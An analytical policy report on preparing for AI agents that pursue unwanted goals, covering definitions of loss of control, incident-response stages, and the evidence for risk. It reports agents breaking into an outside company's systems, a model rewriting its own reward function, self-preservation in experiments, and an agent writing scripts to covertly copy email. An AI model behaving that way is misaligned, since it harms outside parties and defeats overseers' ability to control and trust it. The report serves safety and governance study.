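# Planning for AI agents that pursue unwanted goals: policy instruments for maintaining control

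## AI agents, unwanted goals and the stages of a plan

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as code, web browsing or payments, with little human direction. Agents sometimes pursue goals that neither their developer nor their user intended. Planning for that possibility is a young branch of AI policy. It concerns policy instruments, which are the rules, powers, duties, standards and incentives that governments and companies use to change what developers, users or agents do. Until recently, planners worked mostly from imagined scenarios. Then, between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to a security executive's count in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* About half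 of the cases reached an outside party. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model produces useful text or code. On its own, a model only answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, explains how developers turn a model into an agent. They add ordinary software, called scaffolding, that connects the model to tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface.

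The scaffolding runs in a loop. It gives the model a task and a description of the available tools, and the model replies with an action, such as a web search or a few lines of code. The scaffolding carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action, and so on until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it. For larger jobs, one agent may delegate parts of the work to others. Nobody has to approve the individual steps, although the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) can require its own approval for some of them. Agents are working for longer between human checks. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of software tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

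An agent also needs credentials to use many of its tools. These are the passwords, keys or accounts that make other computer systems accept its requests. Credentials largely determine what an agent can do, and they often allow more than its task requires. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes an agent's affordances, which are the actions its tools and surroundings make possible, from its permissions, which are the actions someone has authorised. For example, a company may let a purchasing agent, like the one in Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, compare offers but not place orders. If the account the agent uses to compare offers also accepts orders, then ordering is an affordance without a permission. The company can remove that affordance by giving the agent an account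 that cannot place orders, but not by telling it not to order.

### Where unwanted goals come from

An unwanted goal is an aim that an agent's behaviour serves but that its developer and user did not intend. This definition applies whether or not the agent has anything like a wish. Misalignment is a broader term for any mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. It can arise in at least three ways, which require different fixes.

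The simplest case is a badly specified task. For example, a manager who wants customers' messages answered might tell an agent to get the support inbox down to zero by Friday, and the agent might archive the messages without replying. This can happen even if nothing went wrong in the agent's training.

A second source of unwanted goals is a shortcut that training rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If a developer trains a customer-service agent on the share of customers who mark their problem as solved, the agent may score as well by assuring customers that the fault is gone as by repairing it. Researchers call this reward hacking and have seen it in experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human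 evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests for the same pattern in agents, using classic safety puzzles rewritten as text tasks. Each task has a reward that the model can observe and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Before any further training, models collected high visible reward and did worse on the hidden measure. Training them on the visible reward widened the gap, because they settled early on strategies that already earned reward and never found the safer ones. The pattern held in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, which are small by current standards, so the training result is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how often it operates in leading systems.

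Learning a shortcut in one task can lead a model to misbehave in others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) summarizes work at Anthropic in which a model learned to exploit its scoring in coding exercises and then, in some evaluations, behaved in ways resembling sabotage. Certain changes to the training reduced the effect.

The remaining source is a lasting aim that differs from the intended one. Suppose a purchasing agent is trained only on catalogues that list the approved supplier first. It may learn to buy from the approved supplier or to buy whatever comes first, and its training results would be the same either way. At a company that sorts its catalogue differently, an agent that had learned the second rule would keep placing orders competently, but with the wrong supplier. Researchers have produced this failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation, in a video game. They trained an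 agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. Bengio and colleagues report that when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Bengio and colleagues group the bad instruction and the bad training score together, since in both cases the stated goal is an imperfect stand-in for the real one. Policymakers have a reason to separate them, because different people can fix them. A user can rewrite an instruction, but changing what training rewarded requires access to the model and the means to retrain it, which usually means the developer has to do it. A lasting aim is harder still to fix, because it may appear only in conditions unlike those of training. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that over a long task, even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects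 it. One proposed remedy is to score each intermediate step as well as the final answer. The evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where a person or program can check steps one at a time, and it does not show that the method would catch an agent that pursues a wrong goal through steps that each look reasonable.

An investigator who has a record of only one bad action may be unable to tell which source produced it. The inbox agent could have followed a careless instruction, or it could have learned in training that empty inboxes score well. Rewriting the instruction would fix only the first problem.

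Hijacking is a separate problem. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them. The unwanted goal is then the attacker's, and the remedy is mostly ordinary computer security.

### Who can intervene

The developer, the company that trains the model, usually has the most information about an agent. It holds the training records and test results and, when the agent runs on its own servers, a record of what the model read and did. It can retrain the model, cut off a customer or withdraw the model from use. It has much less control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), notes that such models are also harder to monitor because people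 can run and alter them with little oversight. Developers share little of the information they have. Researchers who catalogued 67 agents found that fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported outside safety evaluations, according to AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025).

A deployer's own systems record what the agent's accounts did, such as which files they opened and which payments they made. These records have the advantage that the agent does not write them. The deployer can also revoke credentials and narrow permissions. Switching off one machine may not stop an agent connected to several services, because it can continue through the others. Participants raised this problem at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident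 Response and Security Gaps* lists credential revocation among the areas they thought needed more work.

Cloud providers rent out the computers on which many agents run. A provider can generally see who is paying and how much computing they use, but much less of what the model is doing. It can turn off the machines, which is a blunt measure but one it can take even when it cannot reach the deployer. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, counts data centres and networks among the "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI system. However, a provider cannot shut down a copy running on someone else's hardware.

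Governments have the least direct view of AI systems but potentially the strongest powers to intervene. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways the US government might learn of a dangerous system: regular interviews with developers' staff, tests by a government institute, formal reports from companies, whistleblowers and public sources. Nearly all of these depend on what companies or their employees choose to reveal, and at the time developers gave government testers access only voluntarily. Wasil and colleagues argue that, once warned, the government should halt further development of the system and secure its weights within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the government has the legal power to do this.

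So the party with the clearest view of an agent may not be the one best placed to stop it, and contracts do not always settle who must tell whom. In NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from November, the institute still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the current US administration's name for AI in general.)

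### The stages of a plan

Planners divide the work into stages. Suppose the purchasing agent starts placing orders that nobody asked for.

- **Prevention** is whatever the company did beforehand, such as giving the agent an account that cannot spend above a set sum.
- **Detection** is the alert about an order without a request behind it.
- **Escalation** passes the warning to someone with the authority to stop the activity. The clerk who sees the alert at night may have no right to suspend a system on which the whole company depends.
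- **Containment** stops the agent's actions and its spread, whether or not every copy has gone. The company revokes the credentials, freezes payments and looks for other processes that the agent started.
- **Recovery** covers cancelling the orders, repairing the cause and deciding when the agent may run again.

Most of this planning comes from computer security. The 2012 edition of NIST's guide to handling security incidents, SP 800-61, set out a four-phase cycle, and Gruetzemacher maps the newer work on AI onto it. In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which builds on the guide's latest revision and sets out voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents.

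| Stage | SP 800-61 (2012) | Somani and colleagues | Gruetzemacher | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Preparation | No separate stage | Resilience | Prepare |
| Detection | Detection and analysis | Detection | Detection, verification | Detect |
| Escalation | No separate stage | Escalation | No separate stage | No separate stage |
| Containment | Containment, eradication | Containment and mitigation | Containment, threat neutralisation | Respond |
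| Recovery | Recovery, post-incident activity | No separate stage | Recovery | Recover, report |

The borrowed routine is useful because many organisations already have staff who know it, but it fits AI agents imperfectly. In an ordinary security incident a computer system is the target, whereas in what the three agencies call a control incident the AI system is the source. The same agent may also behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Speed is another difficulty. According to NIST's workshop report, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

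Gruetzemacher also warns against lifting restrictions before removing the threat. Containment leaves the agent in existence, so responders would be back where they started. The agencies' practices include a more modest version of this warning, advising operators to confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports.

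### How the planning literature developed

In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues noted that the US National Preparedness Report did not include AI-related risk. They borrowed methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, which prepare for threats of unknown timing, and examined what the federal government could detect and do in three scenarios: an AI system escapes control, model weights are stolen, or someone makes biological weapons with a public model. Two months later, an international group of experts, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 placed AI security incidents on a monitoring list alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

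In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine, an instruction that Raunak and Cihon (2026) later presented at NIST's workshop. The study by Somani and colleagues, published the same month, groups its recommendations under detection, escalation and containment, and divides them between governments and developers. That autumn, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported on four exercises in which a simulated National Security Council had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. In November, Stix and colleagues shifted attention from what a model can do to where organisations deploy it and what they let it access.

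Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, addresses catastrophes and goes as far as shutting down power grids. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, published that October, address smaller and more frequent incidents in which an agent under test does something significant that nobody instructed it to do. They can draw on real cases, but they were written mainly for organisations that train and test agents. They give much less guidance to the organisations those agents reach, and the executive writing in TechRadar complains about this at length.

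All of these plans, and every instrument in them, assume that someone will notice misbehaviour in time and be able to stop it. A limit on permissions can work while nobody is watching, but someone still has to find any flaws in it, and the three agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Liability requires someone to trace the harm to an agent, and it prevents further harm only if the party who pays can change what the agent does.

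Planners disagree about how safe the first assumption is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) assumes that control will usually slip gradually, which would leave time for warnings to work. Gruetzemacher thinks that some kinds of failure could happen too fast for any human decision. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection has already fallen behind what agents can do, and that containment is impossible without detection. The second assumption can fail even when the first one holds, because a government may know exactly which open-weight model is causing harm and still be unable to reach every computer that runs it.

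## What counts as losing control

Anyone who writes a plan for loss of control has to decide what would trigger the plan, and experts disagree about this even when they look at the same event. In November 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and gave the break-in at Hugging Face as the example, according to the Hindustan Times. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, had been more cautious in September. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* presents the same incident as a warning about one possible route to loss of control. The disagreement is partly about wording, but the wording matters once a law or an emergency plan depends on it.

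### The definitions

Bengio and colleagues give the narrowest of the main definitions. They define loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many different kinds of task) and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This excludes cases where anybody can still direct the system, or where regaining control would be costly but not extremely so. The cost here is that of regaining control, which can be small even when the damage is enormous.

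Somani and colleagues at RAND, whom Stix and colleagues quote, define loss of control as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition includes failures that are easy to recover from, and failures that ended harmlessly but could have gone very badly.

The UN panel's definition is broader still. According to the press release for its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. This definition sets no minimum harm or cost of recovery. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group behind the narrow definition and co-chairs the panel behind this one, so the difference probably comes from the groups' purposes. The earlier group was writing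 about particularly severe scenarios, while the panel was studying an incident that people had already stopped.

The panel's wording is ambiguous. Saying that someone cannot direct, constrain or stop a system ordinarily means they can do none of the three, but a regulator might count failure at any one of them as losing control. On that reading, a company whose agent ignores an instruction has lost control even if it can switch the agent off immediately.

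The Institute for Security and Technology defines loss of control from the operator's perspective, as an AI system departing so far from its authorised constraints that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" outcomes that nobody wanted. Under this definition, control is lost only if the system has broken a constraint and the operator cannot undo the damage. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes the developer's perspective and says control fails when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Requiring prediction is demanding, because developers often cannot predict how a capable agent will solve a problem, which is much of the reason for using one.

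Whittlestone and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in the UK, define loss of control by its conditions, which Gruetzemacher lists as misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment. Corrigibility usually means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down, so the dangerous condition is presumably its absence. Empowerment is roughly how much the system has the means to do. Bengio gave a similar list when the UN panel published its brief (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it), but without corrigibility. That omission matters because a capable agent with the wrong goal is much less alarming if it stops when told. Conditions are also more practical than definitions that describe an outcome, because a company can check for them before anything has happened.

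Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that hardly anyone in this literature first explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. A claim that control has been lost must also specify who lost it and of what, since a hospital may lose control of its appointments while the developer keeps full control of the model that books them. The definition is broad. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time, which makes the concept a poor trigger for emergency measures. It is still useful to ask who has lost control, and of what, when applying any other definition.

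### Degrees of loss and levels of warning

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They rate events by severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. After plotting 12 scenarios from the literature on these two axes, they distinguish three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and its cost stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. A strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

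The scheme's boundaries are deliberately inexact, but it also has gaps. It has no name for an event that does little harm but never ends. For example, copies of an open-weight agent could keep sending junk messages from computers nobody can trace. They would do little harm at first, but might do a great deal if they later reached something valuable. The scheme also has no obvious place for a permanent loss of control that humanity survives.

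The Institute for Security and Technology uses five warning levels, above a baseline of zero, to describe the overall risk of losing control, much as the UK's terrorism threat level does for terrorism. The levels are based on seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
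| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several deployments; two or more indicators in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Compromised control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and harm at scale |

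The institute took no position on which level applied in February 2026. The incidents of that summer would have made the choice harder. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation, which points to Level 1, but they compromised an outside company's systems, which looks more like Level 4. It is also unclear how many of a level's criteria must be present at once. And since the levels describe the world as a whole, a company cannot use them to determine whether it has lost control of a particular agent.

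### Adversarial and accidental loss

Gruetzemacher adopts the narrow definition from Bengio and colleagues and excludes scenarios in which regaining control is impossible, since no response plan would help with those. The remaining scenarios divide into two types. In an adversarial loss, an advanced AI system intentionally works to undermine human control. In an accidental loss, overseers lose control of the overall system even though nothing is working against them. This can happen when several agents interact faster than people can follow, or when each agent's actions provoke further actions by others. Gruetzemacher's example of the latter is automated competition that drains energy supplies or financial liquidity (the ready money that lets markets function) before anyone can intervene. Finally, people may rely on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills to manage without them,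 or cannot agree to switch them off.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversaries from runaway interactions in order to propose different containment measures for each. An adversary adapts to each countermeasure, but a runaway interaction ends once someone breaks the link between the systems.

The word "intentionally" is a weakness, because it could draw responders into an argument about machine minds that they have no time for. A better test would be whether the system changes its behaviour in response to attempts to stop it. An agent that finds a new route each time someone blocks the old one needs the adversarial response, even if it is only trying to finish its task. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, discusses incidents at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute and argues that excessive persistence deserves as much attention as open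 hostility.

Dependence on AI systems does not fit well under the accidental type of loss of control. Breaking the link stops a runaway auction, but if a city's hospitals cannot work without an AI system, breaking the link would itself cause a disaster. Gruetzemacher concedes that the types overlap somewhat, but this is a different problem, because the proposed remedy may be unusable.

Another, older distinction is between active and passive loss of control. The House of Lords Library gives several causes of passive loss: decisions too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, too much trust in automated decisions, and competition that pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise. In active loss, the system itself undermines control, because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned. Bengio and colleagues state in a footnote that their chapter covers only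 active loss. Gruetzemacher quotes their definition but also counts dependence as loss of control, so the same definition covers different events in the two documents.

### Error, misuse and hijacking

An agent that makes a mistake and stops when told is unreliable, but its operator still has control. Bengio and colleagues therefore classify today's unwanted outputs as reliability problems rather than loss of control. The distinction depends on whether intervention works, not on the size of the mistake, since a bad recommendation that nobody checks can do more harm than an agent that nobody can stop for an hour.

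Misalignment is also distinct from loss of control. Uuk and colleagues point out that a system pursuing unintended objectives may still be under control if the safeguards around it are good enough.

In misuse, a person causes harm with an AI system they still control, as when a fraudster tells an agent to write scam messages. The distinction between misuse and loss of control is less clear when someone deliberately builds or instructs a system to escape control. Bengio and colleagues mention both malice and the belief that people should have less power over AI systems as motives for doing this. If nobody can stop the system, including the person who released it, the misuse has become a loss of control.

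Whether hijacking counts as losing control depends on whose control is meant. When an agent follows instructions that an attacker planted, control passes from the deployer to the attacker. The narrow definition excludes this case because the system is not "outside of anyone's control". The Institute for Security and Technology's definition could include it, because the operator may well be unable to prevent or undo the result.

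Responders may not know at first which of these they are facing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* recounts that the company initially understood the break-in primarily as a security issue and only later traced it to misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks. A plan that required this diagnosis before any action would delay the response.

### Four test cases

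Suppose a software company tells a coding agent to leave its live database alone, and the agent deletes it anyway, then stops. The company can still switch the agent off, and if it has a backup, it can restore the data the same day. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, this counts as losing control only if there is no backup, because then the company can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome. That seems odd, since the agent did the same thing either way, but the definition does draw attention to something the company can fix.

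In the second case, from Eurasia Review, an operator of a military logistics system discovers unreliable data and suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface confirms the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service, past the deadline for safe cancellation. The article's test is whether accountable people can prevent, interrupt or contain the unauthorised actions in the time the operation allows. That time has to cover detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the order and confirming that it worked. If those steps take 10, 15, 5 and 10 minutes, and the lorries leave in half an hour, the operator is 10 minutes short and control has failed for that operation. The test doesn't require proof that the agent meant to defy anyone, and the agent doesn't have to be misaligned, because the stop order may never have reached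 it.

The third case is a market crash. Trading agents at a dozen firms each follow their owners' instructions and stay within their limits. One sells, the others react to the falling price by selling too, and the market collapses in minutes. Russell thinks that loss of control "could easily occur in financial markets", but he had in mind agents that break rules, and none of these agents has broken any. Uuk and colleagues argue that a system which robustly pursues its developer's objectives will remain controllable. That may hold for each agent separately, but it does not carry over to the market they form together. The exchange can still halt trading at little cost, so the narrow definition does not apply, however large the losses.

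In the last case, a city has handed the scheduling of hospitals, buses and benefit payments to AI agents. The agents perform well, but over ten years the staff who knew how to do the work leave, and the city can no longer manage without the agents. The city is still in control if officials can set new priorities and see the agents carry them out. It then depends on the agents as it depends on electricity, which nobody calls a loss of control. But if every correction fails or takes years, the city's formal power to switch the agents off gives it very little control. Chin and colleagues cite research by Kulveit and others (2025) on how this might happen to a whole civilisation, with the economy, culture and the state each drifting away from what people want.

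Most verdicts in the table follow from the wording of the definitions alone. Only Gruetzemacher gives examples close to the last two cases.

| Definition | Deleted database | Suspended logistics agent | Market crash | Slow dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No | No | No, if a trading halt works | Fits the wording, but they set it aside |
| Somani and colleagues | Only if potentially catastrophic | Yes, if the shipments are vital | Yes, if the agents are general-purpose | Unclear |
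| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation, or bounded if the damage is great | Bounded | Outside their scope |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Only without a backup | Yes, once the orders are irreversible | No, the agents broke no constraint | No, for the same reason |
| Whittlestone and Hobbs | Probably not, if the agent accepts correction | Doubtful, if only the stop order failed | Probably not, without misalignment | Only if the agents are misaligned |
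| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | No, the company can stop the agent | Yes, until someone finds the process | Not for any single agent | Only if corrections no longer work |
| Gruetzemacher | No | No | Accidental, if catastrophic | Accidental, if catastrophic |

The definitions disagree on every case. They disagree most about the market crash, because several of them require a single system to have exceeded its limits. A regulator who relied on those definitions would have no grounds to act on a failure that arises from interactions between firms' agents, since each firm could truthfully report that its own agent stayed within its limits.

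### When a duty should begin

A broad definition of losing control triggers duties often. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or about 340 in total, the newspaper reports. If each one obliged an official to convene an emergency meeting, people would soon stop taking the meetings seriously. Stix and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" problem and blame it partly on loose definitions. One bill before the US Senate would count any system that operates beyond its intended scope, a definition that covers the deleted database and many ordinary mistakes.

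A narrow definition has the opposite fault of applying too late. Under Bengio and colleagues' wording, a duty would begin only when nobody had control and recovery was already extremely costly, by which point a warning could not prevent much. Responders also cannot know in the first hours how costly recovery will be, because they find out only by trying. The Institute for Security and Technology raises a similar worry about its own scale, that the systems concerned may already be in wide use by Level 4.

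It makes sense to use different definitions of losing control for different purposes. A low threshold suits record-keeping, which imposes little burden. Even small incidents are worth recording because, as the UN panel observes, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Drastic measures, such as shutting down a data centre that other people rely on, need a threshold much closer to the narrow definition. The threshold for notifying a regulator falls somewhere between.

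Harm alone would be a poor basis for any of these thresholds. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. This incident would rank very low on a scale of severity, but it is a more useful warning than many incidents that cost money.

Graded thresholds create a new difficulty, because the organisation that grades an incident is often the one that would bear the consequences of a high grade. Eurasia Review's article offers a partial remedy. It separates evidence that an agent exceeded its authority from evidence that nobody could contain it in time, and adds a third category, unverified control, for cases where the records are missing or unreliable. Without this category, an organisation could keep a dangerous agent running because it cannot prove that anything is wrong. For consequential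 operations, the article would require the organisation to show that its control still works and, until it can, to reduce the agent's permissions in proportion to the doubt. One lost log file would not justify a shutdown, but it might justify suspending the agent's power to place orders until someone finds out what happened.

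## The case for planning ahead and the objections to it

Suspending an agent costs money, and so do the staff, drills and spare systems that allow a company to do it quickly. Someone has to pay for these before anything has gone wrong, and nothing may ever go wrong. The argument for paying anyway has four premises:

1. Trained agents will sometimes pursue unwanted goals.
2. Some of these agents will be able to do severe harm or resist correction.
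3. Training and testing will not reliably prevent this.
4. Preparation reduces the expected harm by more than it costs.

A sceptic needs to reject only one of them. Someone could consistently think that agents will often misbehave but stay too weak to do much damage, or that they will be dangerous but no plan would stop them.

### Unwanted goals and careless instructions

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager connects to a military computer and starts what he takes to be a game. The computer, designed to win simulated wars, tries to launch real missiles, though it never rebels against anyone. Some critics see AI agents the same way. They argue that agents cause harm because people fail to specify limits, not because the agents go rogue, and that talk of unwanted goals mainly excuses careless managers and engineers.

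The critics are right that limits are hard to specify. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly observe that people who outsource software development find that stating exactly what they want takes a surprising share of the effort. But this difficulty supports the first premise, because a goal can be unwanted whatever its origin. An agent that does harm by following a careless instruction is an example of the problem, and such cases will be more common if good instructions are hard to write.

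The objection is stronger as advice about remedies. If every case came from a missing limit, companies could rely on clearer instructions and narrower permissions, and would need emergency plans much less. But some evidence suggests that not every case does. Uuk and colleagues note that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the developer specified the task correctly. They also discuss an experiment by Denison and others (2024), who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1% of the time in new settings, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. The set-up was artificial, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary products.

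Real incidents are harder to classify. A clearer instruction might or might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, for example.

An AI system that pursues exactly the goal its owner wants can still endanger everyone else. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that if two rival groups each align an AI system to their own narrow interests, the two systems will be in conflict.

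### Severe harm and resistance to correction

An agent can do severe harm without resisting anyone. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". The theory holds that in a system with many interacting parts and little slack, small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Companies are now adding fast and unpredictable agents to such systems. Jackson cites scenarios with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. They are based on analogies with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters and are not forecasts, and even the largest falls well short of a national catastrophe.

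The evidence that agents could resist correction is thinner. In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of it. They took eight properties that the literature describes as relevant to losing control, gathered 19 experimental studies, and graded 25 pairings of a study with a property. Three of the authors independently judged each pairing on three questions:

- Does the test measure the property it claims to measure?
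- Does it cover the whole property?
- Would the result hold outside the experiment?

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and a majority vote settled disagreements. A single "insufficient" made the evidence speculative. If most scores were "proceed with caution", the property was weakly plausible, or weakly implausible if the study had found against it. A majority of "reasonable" scores would make it highly plausible or highly implausible. The authors then combined the results for each property and checked how stricter or more lenient scoring would change the verdicts.

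| Property | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
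| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what is happening to it) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
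| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. The evidence is weak mostly because the experiments were artificial. In one study of self-preservation, researchers put 16 leading models through staged crises in which a harmful act was the only way for the model to keep its goal. The models acted to preserve themselves, but a model that was only trying to solve the puzzle might have done the same. In another study, the behaviour became much rarer when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. One study found evidence that models can replicate themselves, and another found that they fell short on the component tasks. Neither followed a model through the whole chain of acquiring resources, avoiding detection and continuing to run.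 None of the 25 pairings scored "reasonable" for holding outside the experiment.

The review should reduce confidence in the second premise, though perhaps not by much. It covers models released up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the best, so it misses the incidents of summer 2026, some of which were realistic in ways the experiments were not. But people stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so that incident is better evidence that agents can do harm than that they can resist correction.

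Better experiments may also be impossible. Nobody can responsibly let a model make a real attempt to escape, so a government that waited for highly plausible evidence might have to wait for an accident. This argument is awkward for planners, because a claim that no ethical experiment can strongly confirm is also hard to refute. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of studies was biased towards the planners' case, because they favoured influential studies and striking positive results attract more attention than null ones. The grades were low despite this bias.

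Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers gave an overall chance of about 19% that people will lose control of future AI systems, resulting in human extinction or something similarly bad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a statement that ranks the risks of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the notable dissenter among the leaders of the top laboratories. Individual forecasts often differ by orders of magnitude, which an overall figure doesn't show.

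Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI behind such forecasts. They regard AI as a normal technology whose effects will arrive over decades. They expect people and institutions to keep control of it, partly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare this risk to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to reveal whether it will happen.

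Their main argument is that organisations adopting a technology won't give a system large tasks until it has performed well on small ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a company gives an untested machine enormous power. But it assumes that dangerous agents fail early and visibly, and that organisations wait for the results. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while still under evaluation, before anyone had decided to trust them with anything. Companies also do not always wait. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, cited by Jackson, almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five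 said it had a mature system for governing them.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes a different step. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from saying that AI's effects will arrive gradually to saying that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. A technology can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. The reply still accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. Those conclusions leave room for preparation. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers the question of how ready society is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

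### The limits of training and testing

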